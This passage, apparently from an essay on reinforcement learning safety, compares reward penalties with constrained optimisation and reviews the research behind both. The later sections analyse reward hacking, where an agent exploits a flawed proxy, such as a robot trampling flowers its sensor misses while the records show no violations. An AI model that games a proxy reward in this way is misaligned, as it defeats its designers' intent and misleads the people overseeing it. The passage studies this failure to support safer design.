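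A weaker version of the result holds for algorithms that reward randomness. Soft actor-critic, for example, adds a bonus for unpredictable action choices, weighted by a parameter called the temperature. The optimal policy then gives every action some probability, including unsafe ones, so no finite penalty rules out failure. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, proved that a large enough penalty makes the probability of unsafe actions as small as the designer likes. Above a finite threshold, the most likely action in each state is safe, and a designer can deploy the policy that always takes it.

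The effect appears in the flower-bed example if the robot chooses randomly only at the start, picking each option with probability proportional to exp(return / temperature). At temperature 1 and w = 3, it crosses 27% of the time, although the detour has the higher return. Raising w to 10 cuts this to 0.03%, but at temperature 5 the robot still crosses 17% of the time with the same penalty. The penalty therefore has to grow with the temperature to keep crossings rare.

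### A penalty that works for any task reward

The threshold in *Safe Value Functions* depends on quantities that a designer rarely knows. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, looked for a penalty that an agent could estimate for itself and that would work whatever the task reward. They allow random transitions, so failure may be unavoidable, and call a policy safe if it makes the probability of failure as small as possible. On entering an unsafe state, which ends the episode, the agent receives a reward just below

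min{R_min, (R_min − R_max) × D / C}

R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest task rewards for a single step. D, the diameter, is the longest time that any policy takes on average to finish, from any state. C, the controllability, measures how much the choice of policy affects the chance of ending safely. It is 1 if the agent fully controls the outcome and approaches 0 as luck takes over. If C falls from 1 to 0.5, the penalty doubles, because a better choice now prevents failure only half as often. (They define C as the smallest difference in safety between any two policies. Taken literally, this gives 0 whenever two policies are equally safe, so the definition seems to need a restriction to policies that differ.)

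In their smallest example, the unsafe state is one step from the start, the goal is two steps away and each step gives a reward of −1. Rewards range from −1 to 0, D is 2 and C is 1, so the formula gives −2. This is right because the route to the goal returns −2, and the agent prefers that route only if entering the unsafe state returns less than −2.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues also state that with any smaller penalty, the optimal policy is unsafe for every task reward. That seems too strong, because if the safe route is also the shortest, the agent takes it even with no penalty. It's better to read the formula as giving a penalty that is sufficient for every task reward within the given range, though a particular task may need much less.

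An agent cannot easily measure D and C, so it tracks the highest and lowest values it has estimated so far and uses the difference as the penalty. Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested this in a grid world with lava, where the agent's moves sometimes went in a random direction. The learned penalty grew as these slips became more frequent, as expected from the formula. In a simulated navigation task where collisions ended the episode, the learned penalty led to far fewer collisions than a fixed penalty of 1 and fewer than two constrained methods, but returns were also lower.

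The method treats every unsafe state as equally terrible, so it produces very cautious agents. It also does not cover states that the robot can leave, such as a flower bed it can walk out of. Nangue Tasse and colleagues suggest using a fraction of the full penalty for lesser harms, such as breaking a vase, but choosing that fraction means once again deciding how much the harm matters relative to the task.

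### What an excessive penalty does to learning

An enormous penalty can keep the agent from discovering the good policy, even though larger penalties do no harm in theory when the designer wants a hard constraint. For example, a robot that loses 1,000 for its first few steps into the flowers may learn to quit before it finds the detour.

Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, trained agents in a grid world to cross an island without entering the water. Entering the water ended the episode with a negative reward, and only reaching the goal gave a positive one. A DQN agent that met the penalty early learned to estimate low returns everywhere, even far from the water. It ended up moving back and forth between two or three squares near the start until time ran out. A second agent, whose input also included the distance to the nearest water, learned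 to reach the goal under the same penalty.

So the first agent had failed to learn where the danger was, and the penalty was not too large for the task. In most tasks nobody can supply the distance to danger, so Mani and colleagues trained a second network to predict from past experience how many steps away the next unsafe state is likely to be. Agents that received these predictions learned faster and failed less often during training on several simulated robot and driving tasks.

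Another remedy is to penalise unsafe actions without waiting for a violation. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) studies agents with a safety filter, a program that replaces an unsafe action before the agent carries it out. The designer can penalise each correction according to its size, so a slightly unsafe action receives a small penalty. The weight of this penalty still affects what the agent learns, and the trained policy is not guaranteed to always choose safe actions without the filter.

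The shape of the penalty also affects how large it has to be. According to *CSPO* (2026), smooth penalties, such as the square of the excess over a limit, typically match the constraint exactly only as the weight goes to infinity. Suppose the robot crosses the flowers on a fraction q of its deliveries, so its average return is 4 + 2q. If the designer subtracts ρq², the best q is 1/ρ, which is 10% for ρ = 10 and 1% for ρ = 100. It never reaches zero, because when q is small enough the penalty ρq² is less than the 2q gained by crossing. If the designer instead subtracts wq, which is the same as subtracting w for each crossing, the best q is zero whenever w exceeds 2. Very large weights also make the estimates that guide training noisier, which is a practical reason to prefer the smallest penalty that works. Massiani and colleagues give the same advice in *Safe Value Functions*, although their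 theorem also allows any larger penalty.

### A better reward for a limited agent

So far the aim of changing the reward has been to keep the agent away from something. A broader argument for redesign is that even a designer who can write down the intended objective exactly may do better by giving the agent a different reward. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, posed this as an optimisation problem. Let F(h) be the designer's score for a history h, meaning everything that happens while an agent learns and acts. For a given agent and a range of environments, the optimal reward function is

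r* = the r with the highest E[F(h)], where h is the agent's history when it learns from r

This score does not include the agent's return under r. The reward is another setting, like the learning rate, that the designer can adjust to get good results.

Singh and colleagues tested the idea on an agent that needs food and water in a 6 × 6 grid. F is the number of time steps on which the agent is not hungry. Drinking does not directly increase F, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. They simulated Q-learning agents with 3,240 reward functions for 75,000 steps each. Every reward function that beat the best one based on eating alone also penalised thirst. The best penalty was 0.04 per step, and performance fell sharply with larger or smaller penalties. Agents that learned from a much larger penalty stayed hydrated but ate too little.

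With unlimited experience, Q-learning would have found the best policy from the reward for eating alone. The thirst penalty helped because the agents' lives were short. *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) extended the argument to other limitations. In one experiment, an agent collects worms that appear in two corners of a grid. The direct route leads through a dark room of two squares that the agent's sensor cannot tell apart. The agent learns a model and plans with it, but the model is wrong inside the room. Rewarded only for worms, the agent kept entering the room and leaving by the same side, and ate 0.0138 worms per step.

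Sorg and colleagues then searched for better rewards, and the best one they found included a penalty for visiting places where the agent's model made poor predictions. With this reward, the agent walked around the room and ate 0.0895 worms per step, close to the estimated optimum of 0.0903. A rounded version of the reward also worked well in a second world, where the difficulty was a strong wind that the model could not represent.

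This is a problem for the view that a designer should add only potentials. The agent already planned optimally within its faulty model, and the 1999 theorem shows that adding a potential over that model's states leaves the optimal plan unchanged. The agent would therefore have kept walking into the dark room. An added reward could help only if it changed that plan.

The advantage disappears for agents without such limits. In another experiment, Sorg and colleagues varied how many steps ahead the agent could plan. Changing the reward helped most at intermediate planning depths. Once the agent could plan 8 steps ahead, enough to find the food from anywhere, no reward beat the designer's own objective.

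The designer must also be able to score what the agent does. That is easy when F counts meals in a simulation, but much harder when the objective includes things that nobody measures. Trying thousands of rewards in advance also takes a lot of computation. In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis later turned to improving the reward from experience while the agent is running.

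### The smallest change that is sufficient

In admissible policy teaching, the redesign problem that Banihashem and colleagues posed, the designer chooses a new reward R to minimise

‖R̄ − R‖ − λρ

subject to the condition that every deterministic policy within ε of the best under R is admissible. R̄ is the original reward, and ‖R̄ − R‖ is the square root of the sum of squared changes. ρ is the score under R̄ of the worst policy that the agent might adopt, and λ sets how much that score matters. The margin ε protects against an agent that settles for a nearly optimal policy.

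If the designer had already picked one policy for the agent to follow, an efficient algorithm could find a nearly minimal change to the rewards. The hard part is picking the policy, because even 20 states with two admissible actions in each give about a million candidates. Banihashem and colleagues prove that the overall problem is NP-hard by translating exact cover by 3-sets, an NP-complete problem, into a reward design problem. Exact cover by 3-sets is the problem of deciding whether some of the triples in a given collection cover every element of a larger set exactly once. An efficient way to find a small enough reward change would also solve this problem.

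This result concerns only the smallest change to the reward, so it is a limited objection to penalties. If an admissible policy exists, a designer can rule out the inadmissible ones by putting a very large penalty on each inadmissible action, though this slows learning.

The problem is easy when actions do not affect which state comes next, because the designer can treat each state separately. The best policy to aim for takes the admissible action with the highest original reward in each state. The designer raises that action's reward and lowers any competing rewards that exceed a common ceiling x.

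To see how this works, treat the robot's choice of route as a single action, with rewards of 6 for crossing, 4 for the detour and 0 for quitting. Crossing is inadmissible, and the designer wants the detour to win by 1. The formula sets the total cut to the other actions equal to the increase for the detour:

6 − x = (x + 1) − 4

This gives x = 4.5. Crossing drops to 4.5, the detour rises to 5.5 and quitting stays at 0. A penalty alone would have to lower crossing to 3 to get the same margin, which is a change of size 3. Splitting the change between a penalty of 1.5 and a bonus of 1.5 has a size of only about 2.1, because squaring makes one large change count for more than two small ones with the same total.

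For the general problem, Banihashem and colleagues offer a local search that starts from the best admissible policy and looks for others that require smaller changes to the reward function. One of their tests resembles the flower bed example. The original reward favors walking on grass, which the designer wants to preserve, and there are two goals. The best admissible policy walks around the grass to the agent's original goal. With λ = 1, the search instead steered the agent to the other goal, which lowered the total cost from 9.46 to 7.92. This policy earned less of the original reward but needed a smaller change to the reward function. A larger λ suits a designer who cares more about performance than about staying close to the original reward.

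## The case for stating limits as constraints

A designer who uses a penalty has to decide how many extra steps an intact flower bed is worth. It is often easier to decide how many trampled beds would be tolerable, and in a constrained Markov decision process the designer states that number directly.

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, give the usual definition. Besides the reward R, the designer supplies cost functions C₁, …, C_m and limits d₁, …, d_m. Write J_R(π) for the expected return of policy π, and J_i(π) for its expected total of cost C_i, discounted in the same way. The problem is to

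maximise J_R(π) subject to J_i(π) ≤ d_i for every i

Suppose the robot may cross the flowers on at most one delivery in five. A delivery that crosses the bed has a cost of 1, any other has a cost of 0, and the limit d is 0.2. As before, a robot that crosses on a fraction q of its deliveries and otherwise takes the detour has an average return of 4 + 2q. The best q within the limit is 0.2, which gives an average return of 4.4.

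### Why the best policy may be random

A robot that makes the same choice every time cannot reach 4.4, because always crossing breaks the limit and always taking the detour returns only 4. An ordinary Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions always has a deterministic optimal policy, but a constrained one may not.

A policy can be described by the probability x_h(s, a) that the agent is in state s at step h and takes action a. *A Sample-Efficient Algorithm for Episodic Finite-Horizon MDP with Constraints* (2020) calls these probabilities the occupancy measure. The expected return is the sum of x_h(s, a) × R(s, a) over all steps, states and actions, and the expected cost is the same sum with C in place of R, so both are linear in x.

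Not every x is possible, because the agent can only act in a state that it has reached. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) expresses this as a balance between departures and arrivals:

Σ_a x_h(s, a) = Σ_{s', a'} P(s | s', a') x_{h−1}(s', a')

These equations are linear too, so the whole problem is a linear program, which standard software can solve. We get a policy from the solution by dividing the frequency of each action in a state by the total frequency for that state.

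For the robot, x consists of the frequencies of crossing, taking the detour and quitting, which add up to 1. The possible combinations form a triangle with the three non-random policies at its corners. A linear function on a triangle reaches its maximum at a corner, which is why the unconstrained robot always crosses. The limit cuts off the crossing corner and creates two new corners on the triangle's edges. The better of these is the mixture of 20% crossing and 80% detour.

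Optimal policies need little randomness. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that if M constraints can all be met, some optimal policy uses at most M more actions than a non-random one. With one limit, a random choice between two actions in a single state is enough. The robot might not need any randomness if its deliveries differed. For example, if one delivery in five had a 9-step detour, with a return of 1, the robot would do best to cross on only those deliveries.

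### The Lagrangian method

Solving the linear program requires the transition probabilities and a list of every state, which designers rarely have. Many learning algorithms therefore use the Lagrangian method, which turns the limit into a penalty and adjusts the weight during training. For one limit, the Lagrangian is

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

The number λ is the Lagrange multiplier, which is never negative. The policy changes to increase L, and λ changes to decrease it. If the policy exceeds the limit, the bracket is positive, so λ goes up. If there is room to spare, λ goes down. The algorithm repeats four steps, starting from λ = 0:

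1. Train the policy on the reward R − λC.
2. Run the policy and measure its average cost.
3. Replace λ with max(0, λ + η × (average cost − d)), where η is a step size.
4. Go back to step 1 with the new λ.

The following run on the flower bed uses η = 0.6 and assumes that the robot finds the best policy for the current λ in each round.

| Round | λ | Return from crossing, 6 − λ | Choice | Average cost | Change in λ |
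| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 6.00 | crosses | 1 | +0.48 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 5.52 | crosses | 1 | +0.48 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 5.04 | crosses | 1 | +0.48 |
| 4 | 1.44 | 4.56 | crosses | 1 | +0.48 |
| 5 | 1.92 | 4.08 | crosses | 1 | +0.48 |
| 6 | 2.40 | 3.60 | takes the detour | 0 | −0.12 |
| 7 | 2.28 | 3.72 | takes the detour | 0 | −0.12 |
| 8 | 2.16 | 3.84 | takes the detour | 0 | −0.12 |
| 9 | 2.04 | 3.96 | takes the detour | 0 | −0.12 |
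| 10 | 1.92 | 4.08 | crosses | 1 | +0.48 |

The pattern then repeats, with one round of crossing for every four rounds of detours. The multiplier stays around 2, where the two routes are equally good. This value is also the rate at which the average return rises as the limit is loosened, so raising d from 0.2 to 0.3 would increase the average return by 0.2.

If building work lengthens the detour to 9 steps, λ rises to about 5 and the robot still crosses on one delivery in five. With a fixed penalty of 3, it would cross every time. But if the detour is blocked, λ rises to about 6 and the robot abandons four parcels out of five. The limit is soft in that it allows some crossings, but the rate it allows stays the same however much reward the robot loses by keeping to it.

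The run also shows a weakness of the method, since no single round produces the optimal policy. A robot whose training stops after round 9 never crosses, while one whose training stops after round 10 crosses five times as often as the limit allows. The designer could get the right mixture here by picking one of the last five policies at random for each delivery. A neural network that changes gradually may settle near the mixture by itself, or it may keep swinging between crossing too often and too rarely, because λ responds only to violations that have already happened.

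### Two early algorithms

*Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) combines the Lagrangian method with actor-critic learning, in which one network (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) estimates returns. The critic estimates the return under R − λC and learns fastest. The actor learns more slowly, and λ changes slowest, so the policy has nearly settled before the penalty changes again.

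A critic needs a discounted sum of per-step costs, but some limits don't have that form, such as a cap on a motor's average torque over a whole run. Tessler and colleagues therefore gave the critic such a sum as a guide, but updated λ from the quantity they wanted to limit. They proved that the algorithm converges to a policy within the limit. Their main assumption was that a policy is already within the limit wherever small changes to it can no longer reduce the guiding cost. The assumption is plausible for torque, because a robot can always reduce its torque to zero. The proof does not show that the final policy earns the highest possible return.

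Tests of the algorithm on six simulated robots capped torque at 25%. Final torque ranged from 15.2% to 26.7%, with three robots slightly above the cap. Without any penalty, a two-legged walker used 24.6% torque, already under the cap, and earned a reward of 3,364. With the algorithm, it used 25.2% and earned only 592.

Achiam and colleagues had a more ambitious aim, to keep every policy during training close to the limit, because a real robot can do damage while it learns. Their algorithm, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), solves a small constrained problem at each update. Starting from the current policy π_k, it looks for a new policy π with the largest predicted gain in return, subject to

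J_C(π_k) + predicted change in cost ≤ d

D(π, π_k) ≤ δ

D measures how different the two policies are. This second condition is necessary because the predictions use data from the current policy and are reliable only for similar policies. CPO computes the multiplier from scratch at every update, so the multiplier does not lag behind. If no nearby policy satisfies the limit, CPO ignores the reward for that update and only reduces the cost.

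Achiam and colleagues also proved a bound on the worst violation after an update:

J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)²

Here ε is the largest expected change in cost, over all states, when the new policy chooses one action and the old policy chooses the rest. The bound is very loose. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, it allows a violation of about 1,400ε.

In experiments, CPO kept to the limit much better than the bound guarantees. In one task, simulated robots earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower zone. CPO kept the cost close to the limit for most of training, while a Lagrangian method often over- or under-corrected. A four-legged robot trained with the Lagrangian method roughly respected the limit until about iteration 350, when it learned to run and its cost rose faster than the multiplier could increase. When Achiam and colleagues started the multiplier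 at 1,000 in tasks with a simpler agent, the agent stayed within the limit but sometimes earned much less reward.

### What changed by 2026

Widely used algorithms such as PPO-Lag and SAC-Lag still alternate between updating the policy and updating the multiplier, according to *SGPC* (2026). Much recent work tries to make the correction faster or smoother.

*CSPO* adds a second correction that acts immediately. While the policy exceeds the limit, the algorithm uses an effective multiplier of

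λ + α × (excess cost) / (steepness)²

Steepness is how quickly the cost changes as the network's parameters change, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the correction. Where the cost is steep, a small change to the policy brings the cost back under the limit and a large one would overshoot, but where it is flat, the policy has to change more. The extra term disappears once the policy is within the limit, so the optimal policies stay the same.

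CSPO kept its average cost within the limit of 25 on all nine simulated tasks, while PPO-Lag exceeded it on four. On all four navigation tasks, CSPO had the highest return of the methods that met the limit. But FOCOPS, an older method, did better on a running task called HalfCheetah, with a return of 2,871 within the limit compared with CSPO's 2,008. CSPO's correction also depends on good estimates of steepness, which are hard to get when costs are rare.

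Another approach borrows from control engineering. The standard Lagrangian update adds up past violations, so the penalty stays high after the violations stop. The earlier PID method also responds to the current violation and its trend. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) also estimates the disturbances that affect the cost and compensates for them. Its formula includes the standard and PID updates as special cases, and the new method reduced oscillation in simulation.

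Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, object to the limit itself. A cap of 25 on the expected cost allows a policy that costs nothing in nine runs out of ten and 250 in the tenth. They instead constrain the expected excess over a budget b:

E[max(0, total cost − b)] ≤ 0

A run that stays well under the budget can no longer make up for one that exceeds it. The agent's input includes the remaining budget, and training covers many budgets, so the designer can choose the budget b after training.

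In a driving task with a budget of 25, the agent exceeded the budget in 9.4% of runs, compared with 36.4% for a version that limited only the average. Its return was slightly lower, at 33.3 instead of 34.0. The formula allows no excess, but the agent may still have gone over budget partly because the training algorithm tolerates a small excess. It does so because a multiplier that could never fall would be hard to control.

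None of these three changes guarantees that the agent respects the limit while it is still learning. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on a method that guarantees this with high probability, and reports policies trained in simulation that worked on real robots without further training. The paper acknowledges a gap between its theory and its practical algorithm.

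### Limits that other people can check

Besides easier training, another argument for constraints is that a limit and a penalty weight are different kinds of number, as Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning*. A limit has the same units as the thing it limits, such as crossings per delivery or megabytes of memory. A weight has no meaning by itself because its effect depends on the scale of the reward and of every other penalty, so it rarely carries over from one task to another.

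They also argue that a limit makes the designer accountable. Anyone with the delivery records can check whether the robot crosses on at most one delivery in five. If the designer changes the limit to one in two, the garden's owner can see the change and object. In the flower-bed example, lowering the penalty weight from 2.1 to 1.9 takes the robot from never crossing to always crossing, but the change looks like parameter tuning. Ramirez and colleagues give the example of a classifier that must treat two groups equally. With a penalty, its developers can accept a small gap between the groups in exchange for accuracy and then report only the accuracy.

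I find this the most convincing part of the case, though it has a gap.

Even when a limit is stated as a constraint, a designer can relax it by changing what counts as a violation, and an audit of the stated limit would not catch the change.

*Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Girgis and colleagues, 2021) shows how to choose costs so that the limits are easy to understand. The team worked on video game characters at Ubisoft, where a designer might want a character to look at a marker 90% of the time and stay out of lava 99% of the time. Each cost is 1 when the event happens and 0 otherwise, so its average is the rate of the event. The designer specifies the desired rates, and the algorithm finds the weights. The team had first searched for fixed weights by trial and error, and good ones became rarer with each added requirement.

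### What the advocates concede

Ramirez and colleagues consider penalties more natural than constraints for soft preferences and for quantities with no clear threshold. If the designer would accept any number of crossings as long as each saved enough steps, a limit of one in five would be arbitrary.

They also concede that training can oscillate or diverge, and that the remedies add new settings to tune. They still think the multiplier's step size is easier to choose than a penalty weight, because a bad weight changes the problem being solved, while a bad step size only affects how well it is solved. In a small classification task, 15 of the 20 step sizes they tried reached the target, but none of the same 20 values did when used as a fixed weight. Results may be more sensitive to the step size in reinforcement learning. *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph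 Form MARL* (2025) tried step sizes of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 on a task with several agents and found very different performance.

A limit may also be impossible to meet. Roy and colleagues demonstrated this by requiring a character never to touch the ground. The multiplier and the updates kept growing, and performance collapsed. They solved this by rescaling the multipliers so that they and the weight on the task reward always add up to 1. Ramirez and colleagues see some value in the runaway multiplier, because designers can take it as a sign that the limit is probably infeasible.

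Limits that are feasible together can still keep an agent from completing its task. When Roy and colleagues imposed five constraints at once, the character satisfied all of them but failed to reach its goal. They then added a constraint that the character reach its goal in 99% of attempts. While the character fell short of that rate, this constraint's multiplier could also increase the weight on the task reward. The character then learned to reach the goal and satisfy the other five constraints.

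Finally, a policy can meet a limit in training and break it afterwards. *SafeOR-Gym* (2025), a benchmark of industrial planning problems, found this problem with several algorithms. Lagrangian methods that learn from stored experience were more prone to violations than CPO and FOCOPS, probably because the stored data came from older policies.

The gap matters more when the environment changes. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) trained eight constrained algorithms to recommend insulin doses and meals to simulated diabetes patients. Policies that met the safety limits on the training patients often violated them on new patients, whose bodies responded differently to insulin. Ramirez and colleagues reply that penalties generalise no better, which is fair, but meeting a stated limit in training still doesn't show that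 a policy will meet it for a new patient.

Kwon and colleagues got better results by adding a program that checks the policy's recommendations while it is in use. The program predicts a patient's blood glucose after each of the most likely recommendations and makes the dangerous ones less likely. If glucose falls below 60 mg/dL, it blocks insulin and recommends carbohydrates, regardless of the policy's output. The check increased the time patients spent in the healthy range by 13–14% for PPO-Lag and CPO, without retraining.

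## The case against trusting any added reward term

Penalties and limits both depend on something the designer can measure. The flower-bed robot loses reward when its sensor registers flowers under the wheels, and the designer hopes this happens exactly when the robot tramples flowers. Sceptics argue that the task reward was already a proxy for the intended objective, and that the sensor reading adds another proxy with its own errors.

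Suppose the sensor sees only half of the bed and the penalty is 3. Crossing the visible half takes 4 steps, as before, and crossing the unseen half takes 5. The designer wants a loss of 3 for any crossing, as the last column of the table shows.

| Route | Steps | Task reward | With the sensor's penalty | Intended objective |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cross the visible half | 4 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
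| Cross the unseen half | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Take the detour | 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Quit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without the penalty, the robot crosses the visible half and scores 3 on the intended objective. With the penalty, it tramples the unseen half and scores 2, so the designer would have done better to leave the reward alone. A larger penalty would not help, because it only lowers the return of a route the robot has already abandoned. A limit of zero crossings fails in the same way, since it relies on the same sensor. The records would also show no crossings, and the designer might conclude the penalty had worked.

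### Hackable pairs of rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave a formal definition of this kind of failure. Write J₁(π) and J₂(π) for the expected return of policy π under two reward functions. The two rewards are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π' with

J₁(π) < J₁(π') and J₂(π) > J₂(π')

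In the table, switching from the detour to the unseen half raises the penalised return from 4 to 5 but lowers the intended score from 4 to 2. The penalised reward and the intended objective are therefore a hackable pair.

A pair of rewards is obviously unhackable if both rank all policies in the same order, or if one of them gives every policy the same return. Skalse and colleagues proved that no other pair is unhackable over the set of all stochastic policies, whatever the transition probabilities.

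The theorem covers even tiny mistakes. Suppose the robot has a perfect sensor, but the designer wrote a penalty of 2.5 instead of the correct 3. Crossing then returns 3.5 instead of 3, while the detour still returns 4 and quitting 0, so both rewards rank the three choices in the same order. A robot that takes the detour on 80% of its deliveries and quits on the rest averages 3.2 under either reward. This is worse than always crossing under the written reward, but better under the intended one. Any error in the penalty creates a gap between the written and intended returns for crossing, and some mixture of detours and quitting has an average return within that gap.

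The general argument also uses mixtures. If two non-constant rewards are unhackable, some policy is best under both and some policy is worst under both. A robot that follows the best policy with probability λ and the worst one otherwise can reach any return in between, under either reward. For any third policy, let α be the value of λ that matches its return under R₁, and β the value that matches its return under R₂. If α and β differ, the mixture with λ halfway between them has a higher return than the third policy under one reward and a lower return under the other, so the pair is hackable, which contradicts the assumption. Therefore α and β are equal for every policy, and both rewards rank the policies the same way.

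This proof works only if the robot picks a policy at the start and sticks to it. For policies that depend only on the current state, Skalse and colleagues gave a longer proof, which uses the fact that expected return is linear in how often the agent takes each action in each state. It holds for any set of policies that contains an open set, roughly a region where the action probabilities can all vary a little in any direction.

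A penalty would avoid the theorem's conclusion only if the penalised reward ranked every policy exactly as the intended objective does. The sensor and the weight would both have to be right, or their errors would have to cancel. Potential-based shaping preserves the ranking of policies, so it leaves the reward exactly as hackable as before. Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers should treat a learned reward as a means of training a policy in a controlled setting, and validate the policy before deploying it.

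### Why fewer policies weaken the theorem

Two rewards form a hackable pair if they rank even one pair of policies differently, but training may never move from one of those policies to the other. With the penalty of 2.5, the detour is the best policy under both rewards, so a fully trained robot does what the designer wants.

The result changes if the agent can choose only from a finite set of policies, such as the deterministic policies of a finite problem. Skalse and colleagues proved that for every reward there is then a second reward that forms an unhackable pair with it and is neither constant nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that this also requires that the policies' visit counts do not all lie on a single line. Two policies are too few, for example, because a second reward can only rank them the same way, reverse them or tie them, which makes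 it equivalent, hackable or constant, respectively.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate the finite case with a robot that decides which of three rooms to clean. Suppose each room is worth 1 to the owner. A reward that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because the kitchen it ignores is worth no more than either room it counts. A reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together, which are worth more. A reward can also safely ignore some differences in importance. If the kitchen is worth 2 and the other rooms are worth 1 and 1.5, the reward can treat all three as equal. But if the kitchen is worth 3, equal rewards wrongly rank cleaning the other two rooms above cleaning only the kitchen.

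If the flower-bed robot can only make one fixed choice, any penalty between 2 and 6 gives the same ranking as the correct penalty of 3, so the designer has plenty of room for error in the weight. But the sensor that misses half the bed still reverses the ranking of taking the detour and crossing the unseen half, so restricting the robot to fixed choices does not correct that error.

Considering only good policies does not help either, because Skalse and colleagues show that the theorem still applies to the set of all policies within any fixed distance of the best one, and to the set of all nearly deterministic policies. With the penalty of 2.5, a robot that crosses on 10% of its deliveries and otherwise takes the detour averages 3.95 under the written reward and 3.90 under the intended objective. A robot that quits on 2% of its deliveries and otherwise takes the detour averages 3.92 under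 both. The first robot scores higher under the written reward and the second scores higher under the intended objective, but a designer who chooses the first loses only 0.02 under the intended objective.

Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition may be too strict, and suggest counting only disagreements above some threshold. They also point out that it treats both directions of disagreement alike, although a strange policy that scores badly on the proxy and well on the true reward is little cause for concern, because training is unlikely to find it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition clearly too restrictive and argues that a good one should specify how low the true reward must fall before the behaviour counts as hacking. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) keeps the definition but applies it to only two policies, a reference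 policy and the best policy under the repaired reward, and proves that the repaired and true rewards are not hackable on that set.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

If the written reward is always somewhat wrong, an agent could treat it as a clue about what the designer wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this inverse reward design. Their key assumption is that the designer tested the reward in some training environment and chose it because it led to good behaviour there.

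They write the reward of a route as a weighted sum of its features, such as the number of steps and the number of flowers crossed. Let w* be the true weights and w̃ the weights that the designer wrote down. Let φ̃ be the average features of the routes that the robot takes in the training environment when it follows w̃. The model of the designer is

P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β w*·φ̃)

The product w*·φ̃ is the true value of the behaviour that w̃ produces, and a larger β means a more competent designer. Bayes' rule turns this around:

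P(w* | w̃) ∝ P(w*) × exp(β w*·φ̃) / Z(w*)

Z(w*) adds up the same exponential over all the rewards that the designer could have written.

Suppose the delivery robot later meets a row of seedlings, but the training garden had none. The seedling entry of φ̃ is then 0 for every reward the designer could have written, so the weight on seedlings has no effect on the exponential or on Z. The written reward is therefore no evidence about seedlings, even if it gives them a weight of 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues combine this uncertainty with cautious planning. The robot draws several plausible sets of weights, scores each step of a route by the least favourable set, and picks the route with the best total. If some of the sets heavily penalise seedlings, the robot goes around them.

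"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method in small grid worlds. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps also contained 5% lava, which the designer had forgotten. In the harder tests, the robot had no lava detector, only 50 numbers per square whose typical values depended on the terrain. A robot using the method entered the lava less often than one that took the written reward literally. The method did worse when the designer defined the reward on the output of a terrain classifier, which could mistake lava for the target. In another test, two sensors agreed during training but disagreed about lava afterwards, and the robot chose a target that both sensors recognised.

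A second flower sensor could help with the half-seen bed in the same way. But if all of the robot's inputs are the same on the unseen flowers as on bare ground, no inference about the reward will keep it off the flowers.

Caution also makes the robot avoid unfamiliar things that are good, as well as those that are bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that the robot will have to ask the designer. Their method must also solve planning problems during inference, which is slow in larger environments, and it cannot work well if no weighted sum of the features comes close to the true reward.

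*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes a method that searches for environments where the current reward might fail, so the designer can revise the reward for them before deployment. In simulated driving, this recovered good rewards faster than picking environments at random or by apparent difficulty. One revealing case was a nearly empty road with two other cars, where the written reward led to a crash.

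### How well experts write rewards

The theorem doesn't show how often designers make mistakes that matter. Knox and colleagues developed eight checks for reward functions in self-driving cars and applied them to the same 19 publications in which they had found so much shaping. They studied ten of the publications in detail, and nine of these gave enough information to calculate the return of a whole trip.

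One check compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway with a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash a higher return. Another check asks how much risk a reward function tolerates, by finding the success probability p at which driving and parking have the same expected return:

G(parked) = p G(success) + (1 − p) G(crash)

If success returns 10, a crash returns −90 and parking returns 0, then p is 0.9, and an agent that crashes on fewer than one trip in ten does better to drive. Knox and colleagues converted these probabilities into kilometres per crash. None of the nine reward functions demanded safer driving than they estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States. Even under the strictest one, driving scored higher than parking for a car that crashed up to about 2,000 times as often as that teenager. (One of the nine came from a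 racing game, where real-world standards do not apply.)

A heavier collision penalty would fix this fault, so the finding counts against the designers' choice of weights more than against penalties in general. Designers may have kept the weights low because a car that still drives badly might otherwise learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a better policy, or raising the penalty during training until it reaches its proper value.

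All eight teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the agent behaved acceptably. This probably removes the most obvious failures, but it ties the reward to one algorithm and one set of test conditions. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that designers cannot realistically do some of the eight checks by hand in a domain as complex as driving, and calls for automatic checks.

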